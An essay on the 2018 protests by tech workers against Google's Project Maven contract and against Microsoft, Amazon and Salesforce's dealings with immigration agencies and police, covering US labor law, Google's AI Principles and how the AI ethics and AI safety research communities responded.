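# The tech worker protests of 2018 and the different responses of the AI ethics and AI safety communities

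## Workers, companies and research communities in 2018

In 2018 employees of several large American technology companies campaigned publicly against work their employers had taken on. In April more than 3,100 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone video, and in June Google announced that it would not renew its contract. Also in June, workers at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce circulated letters against business with US immigration and border agencies and, at Amazon, against selling facial recognition to the police. In August about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter over a censored search engine for China. On November 1 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Unlike the walkout, which concerned the workers' own treatment, the earlier campaigns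 were what *Don't Be Evil* (Changfong-Hagen, 2021) calls prosocial activism, meaning protest over matters that affect society at large.

### Two research communities

By 2018, two loose groups of researchers were warning about AI. The AI ethics community, whose members are also called fairness and accountability researchers, worried about the biases of systems already in use, their role in surveillance, and the power they gave to the companies and agencies that ran them. The AI safety community worried about accidents, loss of human control and catastrophe, mostly from AI more advanced than any that existed at the time.

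*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces the AI ethics community to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and studies of algorithmic bias. It traces the AI safety community to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though many later members arrived through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good.

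Most of the institutions working on AI ethics and safety were a few years old in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) dates the first organized group on fairness in machine learning to December 2014. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, followed in November 2016, and the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University, in November 2017. On the safety side, OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, in August 2016. Other bodies are harder to assign to one side. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, employed safety researchers and also set up a unit for ethics and society in October 2017.

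Universities and technology companies employed people in both communities, and effective altruism was a main source of additional funding for AI safety. Google employed Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who later helped organize the walkout. Researchers in either community might therefore work for a company whose conduct worried them, and they could lose their access as well as their pay if they quarreled with management.

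"AI ethics" also covers several kinds of work. With facial recognition software, for example, a technical fairness researcher measures whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, picks a mathematical standard such as equal error rates, and adjusts the data or the model to meet it. A critical researcher may object that equally accurate software is just a better surveillance tool, and ask whether the police should have it at all. An activist tries to stop the sale. One person can do all three, but many people did only the first. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a self-study of the field's main conference, called for more work on governance and accountability and for stronger ties to real-world issues and the people involved in them. This suggests that the field was not mainly made up of campaigners, and it is a reason not to count everyone who wrote a fairness paper as a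 supporter of the protests.

There was also no sharp line between the two communities. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the two camps as stereotypes that overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out. It was written with the quarrels of 2023 in mind, after a public letter calling for a pause in AI development had increased hostility between them. Belfield, writing closer to the events, treats everyone from laboratory researchers to campaigners, along with some ordinary technology workers, as a single "AI community" with shared conferences and norms. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is on the safety side, and he clearly sympathized with worker organizing.

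### Voice and exit

Belfield borrows the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Suppose a programmer learns that her firm will supply software to a prison she considers abusive. She can press the firm to drop the contract, which is voice, or find another job, which is exit. Being able to leave gives her complaint more weight if the firm would struggle to replace her. But once she leaves, she can no longer argue from within, and if the people who object most leave first, the remaining staff may be easier to manage.

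Around 2018, tech workers protested through letters, and several resigned publicly over what their companies were building. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers generally.

Voice can also be private, as when a researcher takes her doubts to the chief executive over lunch or an outsider advises the company. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recommended a mixture of exit and voice in 2019, telling an interviewer that researchers should "vote with their feet" and could achieve a lot through "soft influence". He did not recommend petitions or walkouts. The supposed difference between the two communities is largely one between collective, public voice and private voice, which American law treats very differently.

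### What US labor law protects

Under the common law, an unhappy employee can do little except quit. Unless a contract says otherwise, the employer can dismiss her at any time and for any reason, as Crain (2024) explains in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 makes an exception for workers who act together. Its Section 7 protects employees' "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or other "mutual aid or protection". Employers may not punish anyone for taking part, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, can order a company to reinstate a dismissed worker with back pay.

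"Concerted" means that workers act as a group, or that one of them speaks for the others or tries to rouse them to act. "Mutual aid or protection" means that they are trying to improve their situation as employees. They do not need a union, according to the NLRB. Its public guide, *Concerted Activity*, gives examples that include circulating a petition for better hours, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and taking a workplace problem to the press. The textbook case, in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*, is *Washington Aluminum*. The company fired workers who had walked out of an unheated machine shop. The NLRB found the firings illegal, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1962.

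The law treats protests about a company's product differently from protests about working conditions. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a Charlotte television station, whose union was negotiating with the company, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs but did not mention the labor dispute. The station fired ten of them, and the Supreme Court upheld the firings because it considered the technicians disloyal. In 2016 the National Labor Relations Board considered the case of a dance instructor whose employer had punished her for objecting that its program for poor families ignored the tastes of the Hispanic community it served. The Board called her conduct admirable but ruled that the law did not cover it, because she was trying to change the product and not her working conditions.

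The boundary is unclear. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court extended Section 7 to workers who appeal to legislators about their interests as employees, but warned that the link to those interests can become too thin and left that limit to be decided case by case. Changfong-Hagen adds that the Board tends to favor management under Republican presidents and workers under Democratic ones. Nearly the reverse rule applies to government employees, whom the First Amendment can protect when they speak on matters of public concern but not when they air a grievance about their own jobs.

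Under these precedents, the Google walkout over harassment and unequal treatment at work had a strong legal basis, but the Maven letter did not. Crain thinks protests over a company's choice of customers fail on two separate grounds, because the workers cannot easily show a material interest of their own and because the protests challenge management's right to direct the business. A union would not have solved the problem, since an employer has no duty to bargain over such choices.

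Later cases mostly support her view. In late 2019 Google fired several activists, some of whom had protested its work for Customs and Border Protection. The Board's first complaint, reported in KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*, left out three of those protesters. Fortune (2021) reported that by September 2021 the Board was also pursuing the claim that Google had fired employees over that protest, but the company settled in 2022 and no ruling followed. Crain believes Google would have won if the workers had not also been organizing a union.

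Two designers at Amazon fared better because some of their organizing concerned warehouse workers' conditions. They had criticized the company's record on climate, and Amazon fired them in April 2020, shortly after their group had invited colleagues to an online meeting about warehouse safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says*, lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board called their work with the warehouse staff "classic collective action".

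Microsoft fired two employees for holding a protest on its campus in 2024 against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. The NLRB's lawyers concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the firings were lawful because the protest was not sufficiently connected to the employees' working conditions. The invitation linked indirectly to an older petition that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, but the lawyers found this insufficient. They also rejected the argument that damage to Microsoft's reputation would eventually reduce employees' pay. As Decker (2026) points out, such a memo does not bind the Board, though it indicates how the current general counsel will approach the question.

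### Organizing before 2018

Workers in computing had protested about products long before Maven. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes protests in the 1960s and 1970s, when Computer People for Peace demonstrated against the Vietnam War at computing conferences and Polaroid employees campaigned against apartheid. No American technology union came out of that period. US law makes one hard to build because workers normally have to win a majority vote at each company, and a firm that hires through contractors splits its workforce among many employers.

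Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* is the fullest account of what came next. It begins with the people who cleaned and guarded the offices. In 1992, after a campaign of boycotts and a hunger strike targeting Apple, more than 130 janitors at an Apple subcontractor won their first union contract. Between 2014 and 2017, another five thousand subcontracted service workers in Silicon Valley joined unions. They earned about $20,000 a year on average, less than the median annual rent in the surrounding county.

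A union organizer and a software engineer started the Tech Workers Coalition in 2014 to bring such workers together with salaried staff. When cafeteria workers at Facebook were organizing in 2017, engineers close to the Coalition handed out union leaflets, signed union organizers in as guests and joined visits to workers' homes. More than 500 cafeteria workers voted to unionize that July. One of the Facebook employees who helped told Tarnoff that he had absorbed the industry's dislike of unions but lost it while helping, and that he had learned practical skills such as finding a point of leverage and working out how much of a workplace a campaign has reached.

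Donald Trump's election in November 2016 brought in many more people. Trump had spoken of a registry of Muslims and of mass deportations, and technology executives were about to meet him in New York. After a meeting of worried technology workers, Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the software company Slack, drafted the Never Again pledge with several others. Its title alluded to IBM's punch-card machines, which the Nazis used in the Holocaust. Signers promised not to build a database of people by religion and not to assist mass deportations. The pledge went online on December 13, the day before the executives' meeting. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, it had roughly 60 signatures on the first day and nearly 3,000 when it closed after eight days.

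The pledge was vague about what signers should do. It offered a range of actions, from whistleblowing and destroying data to resigning, and most were things individuals would do alone, as a matter of conscience. The Coalition's plan was more definite. Tech workers would put pressure on management collectively, as other workers do. In January 2017 it brought some seventy people to the headquarters of Palantir, a data company that supplied the immigration authorities. Twelve days later more than two thousand Google employees walked out against Trump's ban on travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. This walkout was less confrontational than the later one. Google's chief executive and one of its founders spoke at it, and the employees made no demands of the company, which also opposed the ban.

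Relations soured over the following months. In the summer of 2017 a Google engineer circulated a memo arguing that women were biologically less suited to programming, and right-wing websites published the names and posts of colleagues who had objected. Many of these colleagues felt that management had failed to protect them. One of them, Liz Fong-Jones, brought in a labor group to explain the right to concerted activity, so at least some people at Google knew the law described above before the Maven campaign began. The risks of organizing were also known. In January 2018 the software company Lanetix fired fifteen engineers who had announced plans to unionize, and in November the engineers received a $775,000 settlement.

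Tarnoff argues that contact with janitors and guards taught well-paid engineers to think of themselves as workers. He has been involved with the Coalition since 2016. His best evidence is the testimony of organizers, which is a weaker guide to the views of the thousands who only signed or walked out. He concedes that many participants preferred to talk about professional ethics or corporate responsibility. By March 2019 Google had more temporary and contract workers (121,000) than employees (102,000).

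### The claim to be tested

None of this organizing began in either research community. Each claim in the usual contrast between them could be wrong, namely that ethics researchers were visible in the 2018 protests and that safety researchers preferred to work quietly inside the labs. Much of the ethics field was working on error rates, and its reputation for protest may come from a few prominent people such as Whittaker.

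People concerned with AI safety had also taken part in some public campaigns. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter against lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack). By Belfield's count, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by 2020. In April 2018, the month of the Maven letter, fifty researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean university over its work with an arms company, and the university soon declared that it would not develop such weapons. But these campaigns targeted governments and other people's institutions. Publicly pressing one's own employer carries different risks, and this may be where the two communities actually differed.

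The public record is also more complete for petitions, which leave a text and a count of signatures, than for private conversations with a laboratory's director, which usually leave nothing. A safety researcher who argued hard against a contract in private can therefore look the same in that record as one who never thought about it.

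## How the Project Maven petition worked

### The contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Machine learning would pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories, and flag them for an analyst. Conger and Cameron wrote in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the first press report of Google's involvement, that Maven would also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places. People familiar with the program later told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select targets or order strikes.

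Google won its Project Maven contract in September 2017. Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from company emails quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, told colleagues that Google had won a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". She valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, or about $10 million a year. As the program grew, she wrote, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, though she may have meant the whole program's budget.

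The fee attracted Google less than the prospect of more Pentagon cloud work. The Pentagon had just announced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan worth up to $10 billion over ten years to move much of its computing to a commercial cloud. Black called Maven "directly related" to this move. She also reported that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification Google needed for government work, and called this "priceless".

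Google kept its role in Project Maven quiet. It worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. When reporters found out, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was only providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified images. An internal timeline described closer cooperation. In October 2017, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would test the product from June 2018. Engineers kept working with the military on the product, including its user interface, and considered how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

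### The first objections and the "Group of Nine"

Most Google employees outside the cloud division learned of the contract only in February 2018, five months after the company signed it. The news spread on internal message boards and then, around the end of the month, on a mailing list. Some employees were outraged that Google was helping with drone surveillance. Others thought the project raised ethical questions about machine learning that the company should discuss.

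By then a small group in Google's cloud division may already have gone further. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that several influential engineers refused early that year to work on an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from all the others on a network. Cloud providers ordinarily store many customers' data on shared machines, but an agency with an air gap has its own hardware and knows where its data is. Amazon and Microsoft had built separate government clouds this way and held "High" federal security certificates, which allowed them to serve customers such as the CIA. Google held only a "Moderate" certificate, which was enough for almost 80 percent of government cloud contracts, but the missing features could shut it out of parts of JEDI.

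The engineers did not want Google to help the government wage war. After hearing them out, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said only that the engineers had reduced its scope. Colleagues who agreed with them began calling them the "Group of Nine".

A refusal to work disrupts a company directly, since it must do without the product or find someone else to build it. In this case the disruption was modest, because an air gap is not technically very hard to build and Google could easily have given the job to other engineers. The refusal had more effect as an example. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that it was a catalyst for the larger protests, although they spoke anonymously and after Google had given way, when it was easy to see the episode as the start of a victory.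 The refusal also had a precedent in 2013, when several engineers confronted Hölzle after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. They threatened to resign over claims that Google had assisted the surveillance. A former executive who attended the meeting said that Hölzle supported the engineers.

### The letter to Sundar Pichai

Conger and Cameron's report, published in early March 2018, made a dispute among Google employees public. A Google spokesperson told them that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, assured staff that it would not "operate or fly drones" and would not "be used to launch weapons".

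Employees replied with a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted in full. It opened with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and closed with two requests:

1. "Cancel this project immediately."
2. "Draft, publicize and enforce" a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

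The signers said that Greene had excluded only a narrow set of uses, and that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to fly drones or launch weapons once Google delivered it. They also rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, because Google had its own history, a motto of "don't be evil" and direct access to billions of users' lives.

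Much of the letter appealed to the company's interests. The signers warned that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", at a time when the public already had doubts about biased and weaponized AI. They could point to no other consequences for Google, since they set no deadline and did not threaten to strike or resign.

More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter when it became public on April 4, according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They made up about 4 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 70,000 employees according to Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed, according to Privacy International's *Google employees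 resign to protest work for US military*. On June 21 Bloomberg reported over 4,000 signers, or roughly 5 percent of full-time staff. A Jacobin magazine article, reposted by Nexa (2018) on June 6, has a higher count of nearly 5,000, which would still be only about 7 percent of 70,000.

The number of signers was still large in absolute terms, and colleagues and managers could see their names. But more than nine in ten employees did not sign, and the counts do not show whether they supported the contract, feared for their jobs or had never seen the letter.

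### Resignations and leaks

In April, Google defended the contract and continued to pursue JEDI. About a dozen employees were resigning over Maven in mid-May, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). (Some later articles say "dozens", but the reports closest to the event agree on about twelve.) Those leaving objected to the work itself and to how Google had treated the people who questioned it. One described being "less and less impressed with the response". Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity also contributed to some of the resignations.

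Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left Google in April after about seven years, complained to Bloomberg that the company had communicated poorly about the contract and about how the military would use its software. He recalled that employees who thought a decision was bad could once get a hearing from Google's leaders. When managers did share more about Maven, he said, they seemed surprised that people found it so controversial.

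These employees resigned when internal protest seemed to be failing. A dozen people were a negligible loss for a company of Google's size, but their resignations gave reporters a new story six weeks after the letter and lent some support to its warning about talent.

Workers across the industry also circulated a petition aimed at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and more than 700 academics signed a letter supporting the Google employees.

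At the end of May, the leaked emails contradicted what management had told staff. Greene had said at a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million, but the emails put Google's share at $15 million and referred to much larger sums to come. In emails from September 2017, executives had also discussed how to present the deal. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, called it "red meat to the media" and worried that reporters would write that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She and Greene had spent the year promoting "Humanistic AI", and she advised colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images". Black expected the news to come out anyway and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but the company never did.

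Greene corrected herself in an email to staff on June 8, a week after announcing that Google would leave Maven. She wrote that she had not always had accurate information and that the contract "actually was a different number". She regretted not writing sooner, but said a correction would probably have leaked too and started another round of press coverage.

### The decision not to renew

On Friday, June 1, Greene told a weekly meeting of the cloud division that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended. The work would continue until March 2019. Google had not promised to turn down other military contracts involving AI, according to The Intercept (2018). Three people at the meeting described Greene's reasons to Gizmodo, whose report is excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She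 said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had chosen Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively.

This met neither of the letter's demands. The signers had asked for immediate cancellation, but the contract still had nine months to run. A week later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) ruled out cancellation, telling customers that "Google Cloud honors its contracts." Some customers may have wondered whether a petition could interrupt their own service.

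She still defended the work, writing that it was a limited contract for identifying objects in low-resolution drone footage and that its main purpose was to save lives. But she also conceded that Google could not control every later use of its technology. The signers had made a similar point about her earlier assurances.

Officials who had worked on Maven thought Google had made a mistake. Bob Work, who had started the program as deputy secretary of defense, said in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2018) that critics asked what would happen if the technology took lives, but not what would happen if it saved 500 American or allied lives. His argument depends on how well the software worked and what commanders did with its results, and most Google employees could not check either because the program was partly classified. It also does not address the letter's other objection, that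 a company trusted with the data of billions of people should not also supply an army.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, blamed poor communication for the backlash. FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'* reports that he found nothing controversial in the program itself, but regretted that its leaders had not been transparent at the start and had lost control of the narrative. He was at least partly right, since some of the employees who resigned also complained about secrecy. But openness would not have satisfied people who objected to any military work, and both Google and the Pentagon had agreed to the secrecy.

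Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon* reports that some current and former officials feared Google's exit could have disastrous effects. Brendan McCord, who helped manage Google's Maven work for the Pentagon, was less alarmed in retrospect. He said on the Eye on AI podcast that Maven had probably both advanced and set back cooperation between the government and industry.

### How far the petition explains the decision

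Greene said Google withdrew because of the backlash, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute says Google employees forced the withdrawal. Since the two sides had opposite interests, their agreement is good evidence that the protests were decisive. It is weaker evidence that the petition was decisive, because the petition was only one of the protests.

The dates suggest that signatures alone were not enough. Google held out for eight weeks after the letter became public, while it faced the resignations, the academics' letter and the leaked emails. Greene made her announcement the day after The Intercept published its story about the emails. That story probably did not settle the matter alone. Google had already told the New York Times that week that the AI principles it was drafting would rule out the use of AI in weaponry, so management had begun to change course.

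Google's managers had also feared the publicity from the start. In emails from September 2017, months before anyone outside the company knew of the contract, Li predicted much of what followed. Because executives already believed that being seen as an arms supplier would hurt Google, the campaigners only had to keep the subject in the news. The same petition would have had less effect at Raytheon or Palantir, which were open about their military work.

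Giving in also cost Google fairly little. The contract brought in about $10 million a year, and Google could let it expire without breaking an agreement. The company gave up any share of the larger program it might have won later, but it could still bid for JEDI and other military work. If the letter had concerned a business that Google depended on, such as advertising, 4 percent of the staff might have achieved nothing.

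The petition brought scattered objections together in one text with two specific demands. Reporters could cite the growing number of signatures each time they returned to the story. Some employees showed they would do more than sign by refusing to build the air gap or by resigning, while most of the damage to management's credibility came from the leaks. No public record shows how Google's executives weighed these pressures against each other, and the campaign might have failed if any one of them had been missing.

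### The AI Principles

On June 7, 2018, Google published a set of AI principles. Google listed seven objectives for its work, which included avoiding unfair bias and following best practice in AI safety research, so both research communities could find their concerns in the document. It then named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although Google could go ahead despite a material risk if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
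- weapons, and anything else that mainly serves to injure people or to "directly facilitate injury" to them;
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said in the same document that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

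The signers had asked for a policy against "warfare technology". Google's ban on weapons was narrower, and it is unclear whether it would have covered Maven. Software that labels trucks in a video does not have injury as its principal purpose. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps separate the labeling from a missile strike, and on who takes them. Greene wrote that Google would finish the contract in a way consistent with the principles, so she evidently did not think they forbade the remaining work.

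The surveillance clause was looser still, since governments disagree about what the accepted norms are. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the title of an article published the day the principles appeared, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google also reserved the right to judge each case by how easily someone could adapt a product to a harmful use, how unique and widespread the technology was, and whether Google was selling a general-purpose tool or building something to order. The letter had asked for a rule that would also bind Google's contractors, but the principles did not mention them.

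Nobody outside Google could enforce the standard it had published. Google set up internal reviews, including a Responsible Innovation team, to judge proposed projects. Employees could now hold management to the published standard, but they had no vote on how to apply it and could not stop Google from changing it.

### The JEDI withdrawal

The principles faced a large test within four months, when bids for JEDI were due in October 2018. Google announced that week that it would not bid. It gave two reasons in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*: Google "couldn’t be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract required government certifications that the company did not have.

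The first reason is plausible, because JEDI would have supplied computing for many military purposes, and a cloud provider cannot easily track how customers use its machines. Maven's supporters inside Google had valued it partly as a step toward JEDI, so the campaign may have lost Google a chance at a much larger contract than Maven.

The second reason might have been enough by itself. Bloomberg had warned in June that Google could struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap and similar measures. The engineers' refusal may have contributed, but Google was already behind Amazon and Microsoft by then, and a few months' delay on one feature does not explain the whole gap. If Google expected to lose, it also had a motive to present its withdrawal as a matter of principle.

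Google gave a further explanation that fits poorly with an ethical objection. In a statement carried by Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, the company said that if the Pentagon had been willing to divide JEDI among several vendors, Google would have submitted "a compelling solution for portions of it". The two positions are compatible, since Google might have chosen only the portions its principles allowed, but the company was plainly not leaving the defense business. Black, who had announced the Maven deal to her colleagues a year earlier, told an interviewer that Google was "heavily pursuing" government contracts open to more than one cloud provider (Edwards, 2018).

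### What happened to Maven and the pledge

Maven continued without Google. A month after the first press reports, while the petition was still gathering signatures, the Pentagon had given the program an additional $100 million. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. According to Google's emails, Amazon's cloud was already handling some of the work.

In March 2019, as the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. According to his email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, the new contractor would run some of its Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Walker stressed that this was basic computing, not Google's AI products, and said the company's ethics review had approved the arrangement.

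Google's engineers therefore stopped building the software, but the company could still earn money from the program. This was consistent with the AI Principles, under which Google treated general-purpose tools more leniently than custom work. It was hard to reconcile with the letter, in which employees had written that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". The campaign largely succeeded in keeping Google's own staff from building military AI under this contract. It did not keep such software out of drone operations, but employees of a single supplier could hardly have achieved that while rivals were competing for the work.

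The pledge lasted six years and eight months, until February 4, 2025, when Google replaced its principles with three broad commitments to "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". Google removed the list of applications that it would not pursue. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights.

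James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the company's explanation in its *Responsible AI*. They wrote that billions of people now used AI and that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks. They also pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

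Manyika and Hassabis kept the parts of the 2018 text that left the decision to Google: the test of whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and the distinction between custom and general-purpose work. They dropped the explicit bans on weapons and surveillance, which critics could quote against the company. Their argument about competition explains why Google might want military customers, but it does not show that the reasons for the 2018 bans no longer applied. More capable systems could as easily be a reason for stricter limits.

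Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to a former DeepMind researcher writing in Transformer. The researcher pointed out the discrepancy on an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed disappointment. Google could make the change without anyone's consent because the 2018 campaign had won a company policy, which management can rewrite at any time. A clause in a union contract would have bound management until the contract expired.

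Employees also had fewer ways to organize a response. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards began to crack down on internal communication and shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2018, news of Maven had spread through such lists and message boards from the cloud division to the rest of the staff. A DeepMind researcher also told Fortune that by the time Google signed a new classified contract with the Pentagon in 2026, many employees had not heard of the deal, and some did not know there was a letter against it.

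## Campaigns over immigration, policing and censorship

### Why the letters came in June 2018

In the spring of 2018 the Trump administration began prosecuting adults who crossed the Mexican border illegally and taking their children away from them. By mid-June the policy was a national scandal. Agents of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, separated the families. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains and deports people.

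Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote to their chief executives within a week of each other. According to Tarnoff's chronology, the Microsoft letter appeared two and a half weeks after Google's decision on Maven, the Amazon letter came to light two days later, and the Salesforce letter four days after that. Google's retreat had suggested that a letter could work, and the Microsoft signers borrowed the Google letter's wording when they asked management to "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy on acceptable clients.

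They also had evidence that connected their employer to the scandal. In January, Microsoft had advertised its work for ICE on the blog of Azure, its cloud service. GeekWire (2018) reported that the post resurfaced on social media on June 18, and the employees' letter followed the next day. At Amazon, employees could cite a recent ACLU report on the company's sales of face recognition to the police.

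Few executives defended the separations. Sundar Pichai and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, condemned them on the day of the Microsoft letter. Employees and managers mostly disagreed about how far a supplier is responsible for what its customer does.

### Microsoft and ICE

More than 100 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to cancel the company's $19.4 million contract with ICE immediately, to refuse clients who violate international human rights law, and to be open about Microsoft's government contracts. They complained that the company had boasted of helping ICE agents "accelerate facial recognition and identification", according to the text of the letter in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. Outside the company, a developer canceled his contract with Microsoft and an artist withdrew from one of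 its events.

Management condemned the policy but defended the contract. Nadella called the separations "cruel and abusive", and the company said it knew of no use of its products for separating families. Jason Zander, the vice president in charge of Azure, wrote to employees that ICE was only moving its mail, calendars, messaging and documents to the cloud, and that Microsoft was doing nothing with AI or face recognition for the agency. Gizmodo pointed out that the January post had promoted those uses. The two accounts are compatible, since the post described what Azure could do and Zander described what ICE was doing with it. But he spoke only of the "current engagement", and most employees could not check his account of it.

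*CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018) reported on June 20 that Microsoft was keeping the contract. The same day, President Trump issued an order to stop the routine separation of families. This removed the signers' most urgent argument, though many still objected to ICE's other work.

### Amazon, the police and Palantir

The Amazon letter covered two lines of business. Amazon sold Rekognition, a service that identifies faces in photographs and video, to police departments. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, also hosted Palantir, whose software ICE used in detentions and deportations. Business Insider printed the letter, which asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to:

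1. stop selling face recognition to law enforcement;
2. stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and other partners that enabled ICE;
3. disclose which law enforcement agencies used Amazon's services, and how.

The signers cited the nearly 2,000 children whom the government had sent to detention centers since April 19. They also recalled IBM's work for Nazi Germany, as the Never Again pledge had.

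More than 100 employees, some of them senior engineers, had signed by late June. In October, an anonymous employee wrote in an op-ed that more than 450 had now signed and that Bezos had not replied, Business Insider reported. The employee's colleagues were disappointed that Amazon seemed to be strengthening its commitment to police and military customers, according to KUOW's *Amazon designing system for 'dangerous mass surveillance,' employee says*.

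Amazon's leaders answered their staff at a meeting in November, and BuzzFeed News obtained a transcript (*Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*). Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon Web Services. Jassy said that a company with more than 500,000 employees would naturally have a wide range of opinions, and that Amazon felt "really strongly" about Rekognition's value to its customers. Gizmodo understood him to mean that the terms of service were enough to prevent misuse. The terms work only if Amazon finds out what its customers are doing, and outsiders could not judge whether it did without the disclosure the letter had requested.

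Boghani (2020), in *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement*, reports that Jassy was still defending police sales in early 2020 and said Amazon would sell the technology to foreign governments too. That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. The company said it hoped to give Congress time to write rules, and did not mention the employees. It extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021. However, Computer Weekly reports that a Justice Department inventory published by January 2024 listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition.

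Amazon met part of the employees' first demand two years after their letter, when researchers' audits and a national protest movement had added to the pressure. The letter may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the audits and protests mattered more. Amazon continued to host Palantir.

### Salesforce and CBP

Salesforce sells software that organizations use to keep track of customers and staff. CBP had bought it for recruiting and for managing some of its border operations. More than 650 Salesforce employees, about 2 percent of the company's workforce, asked chief executive Marc Benioff to reexamine the contract and to speak out against the agency's practices. Tarnoff describes this as a request to cancel the contract.

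Benioff replied that he opposed family separation but that CBP was not using Salesforce's products to carry it out. He kept the contract, and later that year the company opened an office for the ethical and humane use of technology. Of the agencies named in the three letters, CBP was the one whose agents took children from their parents, but it bought ordinary office software from Salesforce.

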